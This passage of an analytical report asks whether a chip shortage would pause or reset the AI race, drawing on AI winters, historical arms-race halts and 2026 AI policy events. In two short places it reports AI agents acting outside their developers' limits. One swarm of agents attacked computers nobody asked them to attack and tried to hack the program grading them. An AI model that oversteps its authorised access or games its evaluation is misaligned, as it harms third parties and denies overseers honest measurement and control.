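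The shift to statistics was a deeper change. At IBM, a group working on speech recognition had given up trying to write down the rules of language and instead estimated from large collections of text how likely each word was to follow another. One collection, of 100 million words, came from legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the group's system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although each sentence took a whole night on a mainframe. Judea Pearl's work on reasoning with probabilities, published as a book in 1988, brought the same shift to mainstream AI. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in the analysis of language.

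These ideas predated the winter, as IBM's work had begun in the 1970s, but Haigh argues that the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ones. Two general conferences had once dominated the field, but by the early 2010s it had about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision.

Shared tests with measured scores also helped newcomers. ALPAC had to run its own experiment because nobody had a reliable way to measure translation quality, and Hutchins notes that many later evaluations drew on its method. By 2012 computer vision researchers could enter the ImageNet competition, in which every program had to recognise the same images. Anyone could see which program made the fewest mistakes, even if its method was unfashionable.

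The winner that year, AlexNet, used a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Mainstream AI had dropped neural networks so completely that its 1980s textbooks did not discuss them. A few groups kept working on them outside the traditional centres of AI, led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano. Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, which ran on graphics chips, a cheap source of computing power, and easily beat programs that other teams had refined for years.

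The reset view is therefore right that a long slump can change who leads a field and how its members work. But the winter left no norm of restraint. AlexNet and other successes set off a new investment boom, which eventually outgrew the one in expert systems. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, according to figures cited by Senator, who also describes an "arms race" between AI companies. Sutskever later helped found OpenAI, one of the leading companies in the AI race.

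### Lost belief and lost supply

Fortune's *What previous AI winters can tell investors and executives* (2025) points out that both winters began with disappointed funders. Senator lists three ways an AI boom can end: expectations fail, they settle at a realistic level, or the technology meets them and transforms the world. All three depend on what the technology proves able to do. A supply shock, such as a war or an earthquake that closes chip factories, would stop progress without revealing anything about that, so it wouldn't give funders the same reason to be disappointed.

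How much a stall should lower expectations depends on its cause. Suppose an investor thinks there is an 80% chance that a technology is sound. The chance of a year of heavy spending without progress is 20% if the technology is sound and 80% if it is a dead end. After one such year, the investor should lower the estimate from 80% to 50%, and after a second, to 20%. But if a lack of chips halts all work, a year without progress is equally likely either way, so the estimate should stay at 80%.

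A chip shortage could even strengthen belief in AI. Lighthill could argue that faster computers would not solve the field's problems, and he seemed to be right when better hardware failed to make Strategic Computing's methods work. Since then, more computing power has made neural networks much better. In a shortage, developers could therefore say that they lacked only chips, and nobody could disprove it until supply recovered. People would also keep using the AI they already had, whereas many buyers of expert systems gave up on theirs.

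The US and Japan stopped racing because each lost confidence in the prize. A shortage alone would not give today's rivals that reason to stop.

### Could a long halt also destroy belief?

People do not always reason like the investor in the example. If a halt lasted for years, many would stop thinking about future AI, and politicians and investors would find other priorities. The winters give a rough idea of how long this might take. The US government funded machine translation for about a decade before the ALPAC report, and DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle after about four years. Both had seen their projects fall short, so funders who could blame a chip shortage would probably be more patient. A twenty-month gap, the shorter estimate for replacing TSMC's output, therefore seems too short to destroy belief in AI, but fifteen years could well be long enough.

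Some developers' belief that AI will improve itself mainly through better software could weaken sooner than others, because they could test it on existing chips during a shortage. If several years of work brought little progress, recursive self-improvement would seem less likely to turn a small lead into a permanent one, and coming second would seem less dangerous. Rapid progress would have the opposite effect, but then the shortage would not have slowed AI much.

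A slowdown would probably damage AI careers slowly, at least in universities. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers during the second winter. Grants became harder to get, which mainly hurt graduate students and early-career researchers. Companies now employ many leading AI researchers and could dismiss them faster than a university would. But researchers can also return to a subject quickly. Senator counted one paper with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title at a leading AI conference in 2022, and 264 in 2025.

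Budgets could shrink well before belief in AI did, especially at companies with large debts to repay. Losing money may matter less when belief survives. In the 1970s, American researchers found other sponsors after Congress restricted ARPA. A long chip shortage would be harder to get around, because new sponsors cannot supply chips that nobody is making. It would also remove the falling computer prices that helped AI recover from the second winter. Demand from outside AI largely drove those prices down, and researchers with little money could eventually train neural networks that had once been impractical. In a shortage, small groups with neglected ideas would have to compete with rich companies for the remaining machines.

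## What happened when other technology and arms races were interrupted?

In the AI winters, governments stopped racing because they no longer believed AI would deliver the benefits they were competing for. Accidents, debt and diplomacy have interrupted other races while the competitors still wanted to win.

| | Moon race, 1967 | Naval race, 1921 | Nuclear tests, 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | The US and the Soviet Union | The US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy | The US, the Soviet Union and Britain |
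| Cause | A fatal accident on each side | Recession and debt, then a treaty | A choice by the governments |
| Length | 20 months and 18 months | Nearly 15 years for most new battleships | Nearly three years |
| Activity in the interval | Redesigns and flights without crews | Cruisers and aircraft carriers | Negotiations and preparations for new tests |
| What followed | The same race | A new race in the late 1930s | Record testing, then a partial ban |

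### Two grounded space programmes

On January 27, 1967, a flash fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. According to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, investigators found that the cabin held pure oxygen and too much flammable material. The inner hatch took at least 90 seconds to open, and the pressure of the fire held it shut. Managers had classed the rehearsal as harmless because the rocket was unfuelled, so NASA's safety organisations had not reviewed it. NASA's head, James Webb, said the accident was "not going to be permitted to stop the program".

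The Soviet Union carried on and three months later launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, although its engineers had not yet completed a fully successful uncrewed flight of the spacecraft. According to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, at least three senior people objected but were outvoted. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, and Air & Space's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* adds that May Day and a summit of Soviet-bloc leaders were approaching. The main parachute jammed in its container, the reserve tangled, and Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

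Neither country put anyone into orbit again until October 1968. The two halts were so similar in length that they were nearly a uniform delay.

Both sides used the time to fix what had killed their crews. NASA built a hatch that opened in three seconds, restricted flammable materials and developed fire-resistant suits. It also set up a safety office independent of the spacecraft's managers and an advisory panel that still exists. Soviet engineers enlarged and reshaped the parachute container and polished its walls. These improvements were real but narrow, and in 1971 three more cosmonauts died when a valve let the air out of Soyuz 11.

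Much of the rest of the space race continued during the halt. The US launched 87 spacecraft in 1967, according to a NASA chronology. NASA's account of the period describes three uncrewed Apollo missions between November 1967 and April 1968, including the first flights of the Saturn V Moon rocket and the lunar module. Neither machine had flown before the fire, so the halt probably delayed the Moon landing by much less than 20 months.

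In September 1968, the Soviet spacecraft Zond 5 flew around the Moon with tortoises on board. In December, NASA sent three astronauts into lunar orbit on only the second crewed Apollo flight, partly because it feared a Soviet crew would get there first. The race ended when the United States won it by landing Apollo 11 on the Moon seven months later.

The deaths led to calls for cooperation. A May 1967 newspaper article, *Space Exploration A Plea for Astronauts and Cosmonauts to Unite*, said haste had contributed to the Apollo disaster and called for the two countries to share the work, but acknowledged that the idea had become a "banality" of speechmaking. Coe (2022), in *Rendezvous on Earth*, sees 1967 as a turning point because of the personal contacts between astronauts and cosmonauts. Their joint flight took place in 1975, six years after the Moon landing.

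Negotiators finished the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon, before the accident. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text in December 1966, and the US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on the day of the fire, so the treaty was not a result of the halt. During the halt, governments agreed to rescue and return each other's astronauts, which made the race slightly safer without slowing it.

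The Moon race is good evidence for the resumption view. Both governments resumed racing even though the accidents had shown them that haste could kill people, a danger that a chip shortage would not reveal. One difference from AI is that the US had a deadline, President Kennedy's promise of a landing before 1970. Delays therefore left less time to meet it, as in Reinganum's model of a race with a fixed end date.

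### A naval race that became too expensive

After the First World War, the winning countries were in a naval race with one another. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world" and kept building warships after the fighting ended. Britain's prime minister, David Lloyd George, said he would "pawn his shirt" rather than let America dominate the seas. Japan planned a fleet of sixteen modern capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the time).

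In *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, published in The National Interest, the historian John Maurer describes how Britain, Japan and the US all ran short of money at once. In 1921 the British economy shrank by 9.7% and Japan's by more than 8%, while the US was also in a recession. Japan's naval budget had grown almost sixfold in six years and took nearly a third of government spending. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, said he was at his "wit's end".

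Voters had also turned against arms races, which many blamed for the war (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*). The new American president, Warren Harding, had called for a big navy, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to ask him to invite Britain and Japan to talks. British newspapers that normally supported the navy attacked battleships as a waste. Lloyd George thought the age of the battleship was over.

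American and Japanese shipyards were still building when the conference opened in Washington on November 12, 1921. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised the delegates by naming the ships that each navy should scrap or stop building. He had kept the plan secret from all but a few advisers. Within three months, five countries had signed a treaty with these main terms:

- The US and Britain could each keep about 500,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 300,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3.
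- With a few exceptions, nobody would start building a capital ship for ten years. This was the "building holiday".
- Japan, which had wanted 70% of American strength, accepted 60%. In return, the US and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, doubts that the treaty changed much, arguing that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. When Katō heard of the American invitation, he said that Japan had no chance of building its planned fleet and that he wanted to scrap the plan. Britain had assumed since 1919 that it would fight no great war for ten years, and had cut its naval budget accordingly.

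But the treaty lasted much longer than the recession. The US recovered quickly and could have paid for battleships through most of the 1920s, and Britain and Japan might then have felt obliged to compete. The recession made governments willing to negotiate, and the treaty probably helped keep them from resuming the race as soon as they had money again.

America's ability to outbuild its rivals also helped. Harding told a journalist before the conference that if the others refused to agree, the US would race. British and Japanese leaders believed they would lose that race. A government negotiating during a chip shortage could not make that threat until supply recovered, although one that already had far more chips installed than its rivals would still have some leverage.

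Competition then moved to other ships. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but not how many a country could build. Japan built heavy cruisers that were faster and better armed than American ones, and intended them as substitutes for battleships. The treaty allowed more aircraft carriers than anyone yet had, so the US and Japan converted unfinished capital ships into carriers. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to add the missing limits. Another in London in 1930 limited cruisers and destroyers, but in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would not renew that treaty. It later secretly built the largest battleships in the world.

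The treaty did not end the hostility between Japan and the US either. Costlow notes that during the Washington negotiations, Japan's official view of the US changed from a "hypothetical" enemy to an "inevitable" one.

### A pause in nuclear testing

The 1958 halt in nuclear tests was deliberate. On March 31, just after an intense series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the US and Britain to do the same. That summer, scientists from both blocs concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then agreed to a one-year halt from the end of October.

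Everyone knew the halt was coming and tested as much as possible beforehand. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) reports that Eisenhower expanded a planned American test series and that the Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October. Eisenhower remarked that there had been "more testing than thinking". Competitors could not prepare this way for an unforeseen shortage.

The Arms Control Association gives the number of tests in each year:

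| Year | US | Soviet Union | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 (all French) |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 50 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 60 |

The two superpowers averaged 71 tests a year from 1958 to 1962, even though they tested nothing in two of those years, compared with 48 in 1957. Testing had been rising before the halt, so they might have tested more without it. But the pause clearly did not make them want to test less.

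Negotiators could not agree on how to check compliance with a permanent ban on nuclear tests. Data from the last American tests before the halt suggested that monitors could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes this estimate as too pessimistic, but the estimate led American officials to insist on inspections inside the Soviet Union. They wanted about 20 a year and later 8 to 10, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

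The commitment to the halt formally lapsed at the end of 1959, but both sides continued to refrain from testing. By 1961 American officials worried that the Soviet Union was testing in secret, although their intelligence agencies thought this unlikely. The Soviet Union was preparing to test again, and it did so on September 1. The U.S. State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), written that week, concluded that Soviet leaders had probably made the decision in late July, during a crisis over Berlin, after many months of preparations at the test site. In October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever.

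The US followed within two weeks, but it had assembled its first tests so hastily that they taught its scientists little. In his 1962 speech *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, President Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected pausing while staying ready to test because, he said, the best scientists in a free society would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen. If he was right, a pause sets back a country more when it cannot order its researchers to keep preparing.

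The eventual treaty of August 1963 covered less, banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1959 the US had proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect without inspectors, but Khrushchev rejected this as "deceptive". The US proposed similar limited bans in 1961 and 1962. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought both countries close to nuclear war, and in June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired. Negotiators met in Moscow in July and reached agreement in less than a month.

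The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but underground testing became routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race, though it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive.

### Why some breaks led to agreements

Four conditions help explain why the race resumed in some of these cases and governments reached agreement in others. The table lists the failed attempt to ban all nuclear tests separately from the limited ban of 1963.

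| | Moon race, 1967 | Navies, 1921 | All nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Limited test ban, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors valued the prize less | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| They shared the costs of racing | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They could see whether others complied | Mostly | Yes | Not underground | Yes |
| Someone had a specific proposal ready | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Result | Resumption | Agreement | Resumption | Agreement |

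The end of the fifth-generation computer race between Japan and the US suggests that changed beliefs about the prize can be enough to end a race, even without the other conditions. Beliefs changed less in 1921, when governments still wanted strong navies but doubted that battleships were worth the money. In 1963 both superpowers had just carried out more than 200 nuclear tests and could keep testing underground, so they gave up less by signing the test ban treaty than they would have in 1958.

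Burdens did most to restrain a race when all the rivals bore them at the same time and expected them to continue. Each navy faced years of large bills, and fallout spread across borders, but the accidents of 1967 looked like engineering faults that each country could correct by itself. A chip shortage would burden all AI developers, but because the burden would come from lacking chips, it would give them a reason to end the shortage rather than the race.

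Compliance was easy to see when the weapons were large. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign observers could watch, and instruments could detect an atmospheric nuclear explosion from far away. Still, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, anyone could detect the first explosion, but the Soviets had prepared for it in secret for months.

A proposal had to be specific enough to accept quickly. Hughes named the ships, and the limited test ban had been under discussion for four years. In 1967 nobody had a comparable plan for slowing the Moon race. (Current proposals for pacing AI would meet this condition only if they were equally definite.)

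The limited test ban shows most clearly that visibility and a ready proposal are not enough to produce an agreement. The 1959 proposal had both and failed. By 1963 the two governments had been through the Cuban missile crisis, finished large test series and found a political reason to agree. Khrushchev, for example, was quarrelling with China, which the American negotiator thought he wanted to isolate.

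McDonnell reaches similar conclusions from a different set of cases in his own study of nuclear cooperation. He finds that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders think in years or decades, and when cheating is hard to hide. The first condition may also explain why the naval ratio was acceptable. The ratio roughly preserved the existing ranking of the navies, and the limit on bases left Japan the strongest power in its region.

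Three chosen cases can suggest such conditions but cannot establish them. There are more conditions than cases, and the conditions tend to occur together, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Anyone judging in hindsight whether leaders "partly" changed their beliefs can also easily fit the answer to the outcome. Famous races are unlikely to be typical. Governments ran all three races, so the cases offer no evidence about companies that need to satisfy investors.

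## Could norms or agreements on AI form during a forced break?

In the historical cases, breaks led to agreements only when governments had other reasons to stop racing. Three theories in political science support the hope that a forced break could lead to new rules for AI, but each also requires other things to happen. The events of 2026 help to test these theories. Within four months, the US government made one leading developer withdraw its best models, another developer paused its own training, and much of the industry publicly debated slowing down.

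### When do settled policies change?

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy to explain why governments suddenly act on subjects they have ignored for years. It describes three mostly independent "streams": people notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood shifts with elections and public opinion. A policy window opens when a crisis or an election makes politicians receptive. Policy changes if somebody brings the three streams together before the window closes, which may be soon. Sometimes it closes because people believe they have already dealt with the problem.

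A chip shortage would create an opportunity for new AI policy, but everyone would focus on the lack of chips. Chipmakers would propose subsidies that directly addressed that problem. Advocates of pacing AI development would have to persuade politicians that the shortage was also a chance to make AI safer.

Historians of institutions write about critical junctures, which *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. People may still choose to change nothing. One measure of a juncture's importance is how long its consequences last compared with the juncture itself. The Washington naval conference took three months and stopped most battleship building for nearly fifteen years, a ratio of about 60 to 1. For an AI break to matter in this way, leaders must be free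 to do something new, and their choice must create interests that defend it afterwards. Unlike a promise, an inspection agency creates such interests, because it has staff and a budget to protect.

In *Ripe for Resolution* (1985) and later work on how wars end, William Zartman argued that rivals begin to negotiate when they reach a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither can win by escalating and the deadlock hurts both, though not necessarily equally. They must also believe that negotiation offers a way out. Zartman considers these conditions necessary for talks but says they don't guarantee success, and he warns that pain can make a side more determined.

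A chip shortage could hurt the US and China badly without being a stalemate in Zartman's sense, because each government could still expect to win once the factories reopened.

| Theory | What a chip shortage would supply | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Policy windows | A crisis that gets politicians' attention | A ready proposal on pace, a receptive political mood, and someone to connect both to the shortage |
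| Critical junctures | A period in which old plans no longer work | Leaders who are free to choose differently, and institutions that people will later defend |
| Hurting stalemates | Pain on both sides | A belief on both sides that racing cannot bring victory, and a visible way out |

All three theories are easier to apply in hindsight. A historian can find a window behind almost any reform, or conclude from failed talks that a conflict wasn't ripe.

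### The forced halts of 2026

On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the US now has a licensing system in practice.

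The June halt therefore left a new practice in place. That practice affects when a company can sell a finished model, but a company waiting for permission can keep training the next one.

OpenAI's halts came in September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. Parrack cites a September 26 report of a training pause and a September 29 report of a cancelled release. He estimates that forced pauses, the cancelled release and failed training runs together delayed the company by weeks to months.

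| | Anthropic's models withdrawn | OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI's cancelled release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 12 | Reported September 26 | Reported September 29 |
| Who decided | The US government | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What stopped | Access to two finished models | Training | The launch of its latest model |
| Length | 19 days | Part of a total of weeks to months | Not a delay but a cancellation |
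| Aftermath | Both models returned | Development resumed | A new flagship model about seven weeks later |

Rivals don't seem to have waited, except that OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. They don't seem to have gained much either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and on November 17 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). So the two companies that had been forced to halt held the top two places. But a November ranking can't show whether they lost customers in June or September.

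Unlike a chip shortage, each of these halts directly stopped one company for a short time, while its rivals kept all their chips and had strong reasons to continue. The halts are therefore weak evidence of how companies would behave if all of them had to stop, but better evidence of what happens after a scare.

### From an essay to an accord

The calls for pacing began on September 12, two weeks before the reports of OpenAI's training pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the recent incidents had shown how badly agents could behave. He feared that more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

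Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He wrote that current models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 20-month gap in chip supply might provide about that much time, though nobody would have promised to use it for safety.

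He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
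- The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for pacing, according to Parrack. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI development deliberately. But in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Anton Leicht points out that the industry had no agreed standard for pacing. A limit could apply to model capabilities, research compute, or the balance between research and serving customers. Companies would then have to agree on how to check compliance, and the government would have to remove legal barriers and stop any company from defecting.

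President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

Beijing rejected Amodei's slowdown plan within two days, and the foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". The commerce ministry described his essay as proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The essay was easy for Chinese officials to attack because it also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Scott Singer, Leicht's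 co-author, thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

China was more willing to exchange warnings than to slow down. At a summit in Washington later in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify an alert.

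On September 29, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards. The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day of the signing, Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres and announced plans for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

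Kingdon's theory fits this sequence well. The incidents created a problem that everyone could see, and outside audits were a ready proposal that Trump could accept. A speed limit was neither ready nor acceptable to him, so it dropped out. The Accord may also have helped to close the policy window by letting politicians say they had acted. On a more hopeful reading, the Accord makes it more normal for auditors to work inside the companies, which a future speed limit would require. The White House was also considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

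### What lasted into November

Embedded evaluation came closest to becoming a norm. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two leading rivals had adopted much of the first step within about two months. It probably spread because a company can do it without giving up its place in the race.

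It is much harder to tell whether anyone slowed down. The new models in November don't prove that companies had ignored the calls, because Amodei's version of pacing allows training and releases to continue. But without an agreed standard, a company could claim to be pacing and nobody could disprove it.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that everything was now happening faster. He still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He asked for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The Accord had touched on the middle of this list. Amodei's turn to legislation suggests he did not expect voluntary promises to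 deliver the rest.

Trump and Xi held their latest meeting, their third of the year, in Shenzhen on November 19 and did not agree to any limit on AI development. According to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable.

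Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is thin evidence of an agreement, since the Chinese account does not describe any specific safety mechanism. On the same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

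The incident channel was still the most concrete result of the year's diplomacy. Nine days before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But two days before the meeting, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) expect that meeting to bring stability rather than much progress.

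The new American restrictions on Chinese access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. They matched much of what Amodei had asked for in September, so the part of his programme that slowed China became law within ten weeks, without the part that would have slowed everyone. His essay probably wasn't the cause. AsiaOne links the administration's tougher line to a scandal at Nvidia, and officials, who had long experience with export controls, already had a policy ready.

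### Fear and scarcity as causes of restraint

In 2026 AI developers responded to a shortage of chips by signing longer contracts and renting from rivals. The calls for restraint came after the summer's incidents and the acceleration in AI research, which gave developers a reason to be afraid. Amodei gave two reasons for pacing, and neither was a lack of chips.

Fear was therefore the more likely cause of restraint, though the comparison has weaknesses. The shortage was mild, and a complete halt might have changed more minds. The acceleration and the incidents also happened at about the same time, so it's hard to tell which frightened people more. Amodei's proposals would also have helped his own company against Chinese competitors, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in September.

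Fear also led to less than people had called for in September. It brought audits, evaluators and a channel for warnings within a few weeks, but none of these required anyone to slow down. American leaders feared losing control of AI, which was a reason to slow down, but they also feared losing to China, which was a reason to keep racing. Fear didn't spread easily between countries either. American companies had watched their own agents misbehave, whereas Chinese officials read about it in an essay that advocated tighter controls on China.

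A chip shortage would make restraint easier, but it could also reduce the fear that makes restraint attractive. Amodei worried less about the agents of September than about what stronger ones might do within a year. If a lack of chips delayed those stronger agents, his deadline would move back, and politicians could reasonably turn to something more urgent.

The reset view is therefore most plausible if a shortage closely follows a scare. Leaders would still remember why they wanted to slow down, and for a while they would give up little by doing so. Even then, an agreement would require an American president who wanted one.

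### Would a chip shortage help the talks?

Governments would lose less by agreeing to limit AI development during a forced break. Suppose the US and China agreed at the start of a shortage not to train any model above a certain size for 24 months, and the shortage made such training impossible for the first 20. The agreement would delay each country's development by only four months, so it would be easy to sign. From month 20, each could gain as much by cheating as it could have without the shortage, but by then they would have had 20 months to set up and test inspections while neither had much reason to cheat. An agreement that expired with the shortage would achieve almost nothing, because it would ban only training that was already impossible.

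Inspectors would also have an easier job. At the recent rate of growth, a complete register of AI chips would cover only 40% of the world's AI computing power a year later. A year into a complete halt, the same register would still cover nearly all of it, apart from chips in warehouses at the start. The number of data centres wouldn't fall, but inspectors wouldn't have to keep looking for new ones. They would still need better methods; Singer describes the science of verification as nascent.

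However, each government would have more reason to keep its chips secret. When nobody can buy more, a country's existing chips provide nearly all the AI computing power it will have for some time, so a full register of them would show a rival how strong or weak the country was. The Soviet Union resisted nuclear inspections partly for that reason. A hidden data centre would also give a country a larger advantage, because its rival could not quickly build one to match.

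An agreement to stay at existing levels would favour whoever had more chips. The US has perhaps nine times as much AI compute as China, so even if the US described a freeze as neutral, China would see it as a permanent American lead. Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922 only in return for limits on American and British bases. China would presumably want something comparable, such as access to American models or an end to some export controls, which Congress would find hard to accept.

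Antitrust law could become a bigger or smaller obstacle. An agreement to hold back new models would look even more like a cartel if customers were already paying high prices for scarce compute. Leicht notes that some people think the president could use antitrust law to block even the coordination proposed in September. But governments often relax antitrust rules in an emergency. In 1975, after the oil crisis, Congress gave American oil companies a limited antitrust defence for cooperating under the International Energy Agency's emergency plan. A similar law for AI chips would probably help companies share chips rather than slow down, but it would at least let rivals meet legally.

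A chip crisis would leave governments little time to negotiate norms or agreements on AI. Even without a chip crisis, Trump and Xi had to fit AI into a meeting that also covered trade, Taiwan and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. In a severe shortage, ministers and officials who understood chips would be busy trying to get more. Drafting an agreement on the pace of AI development would fall to people with less influence, unless somebody had written one beforehand.

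The cause of the shortage would probably matter most. After an earthquake in Taiwan, neither government would have anyone to blame, and both would want the same plants repaired. If China caused the shortage by blockading Taiwan, an American president who then agreed to limit AI development would appear to be rewarding the blockade.

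## Would safety research gain ground while computing power is scarce?

A shortage could make AI safer even if nobody negotiated anything. Capability research, which makes models more powerful, might slow down while safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm, continued. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for this, since its safety threshold keeps rising even when the firms stop advancing. But safety researchers also use chips, and in a shortage they would have to compete for chips with customers and with colleagues building the next model.

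### More time with the models that exist

Capability research depends on a growing supply of chips, both for experiments and for the final run that trains a new model. Epoch AI finds that final training runs are a small share of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Companies at the frontier have many directions to explore, so they use a lot of compute on experiments to learn which ideas work. A shortage would force them to give up many of those experiments.

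Safety researchers can do much of their work on finished models, and they can learn more from today's models than from those of 2023, as Amodei argued when he called for pacing. In the 2026 incident that most alarmed him, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them.

A shortage would also give researchers more time with each model. Leading developers now replace their best models every few months, so a careful study of one may be out of date by the time it is published. If a model stayed at the frontier for two years, researchers could find a flaw, try a fix and see whether it lasted.

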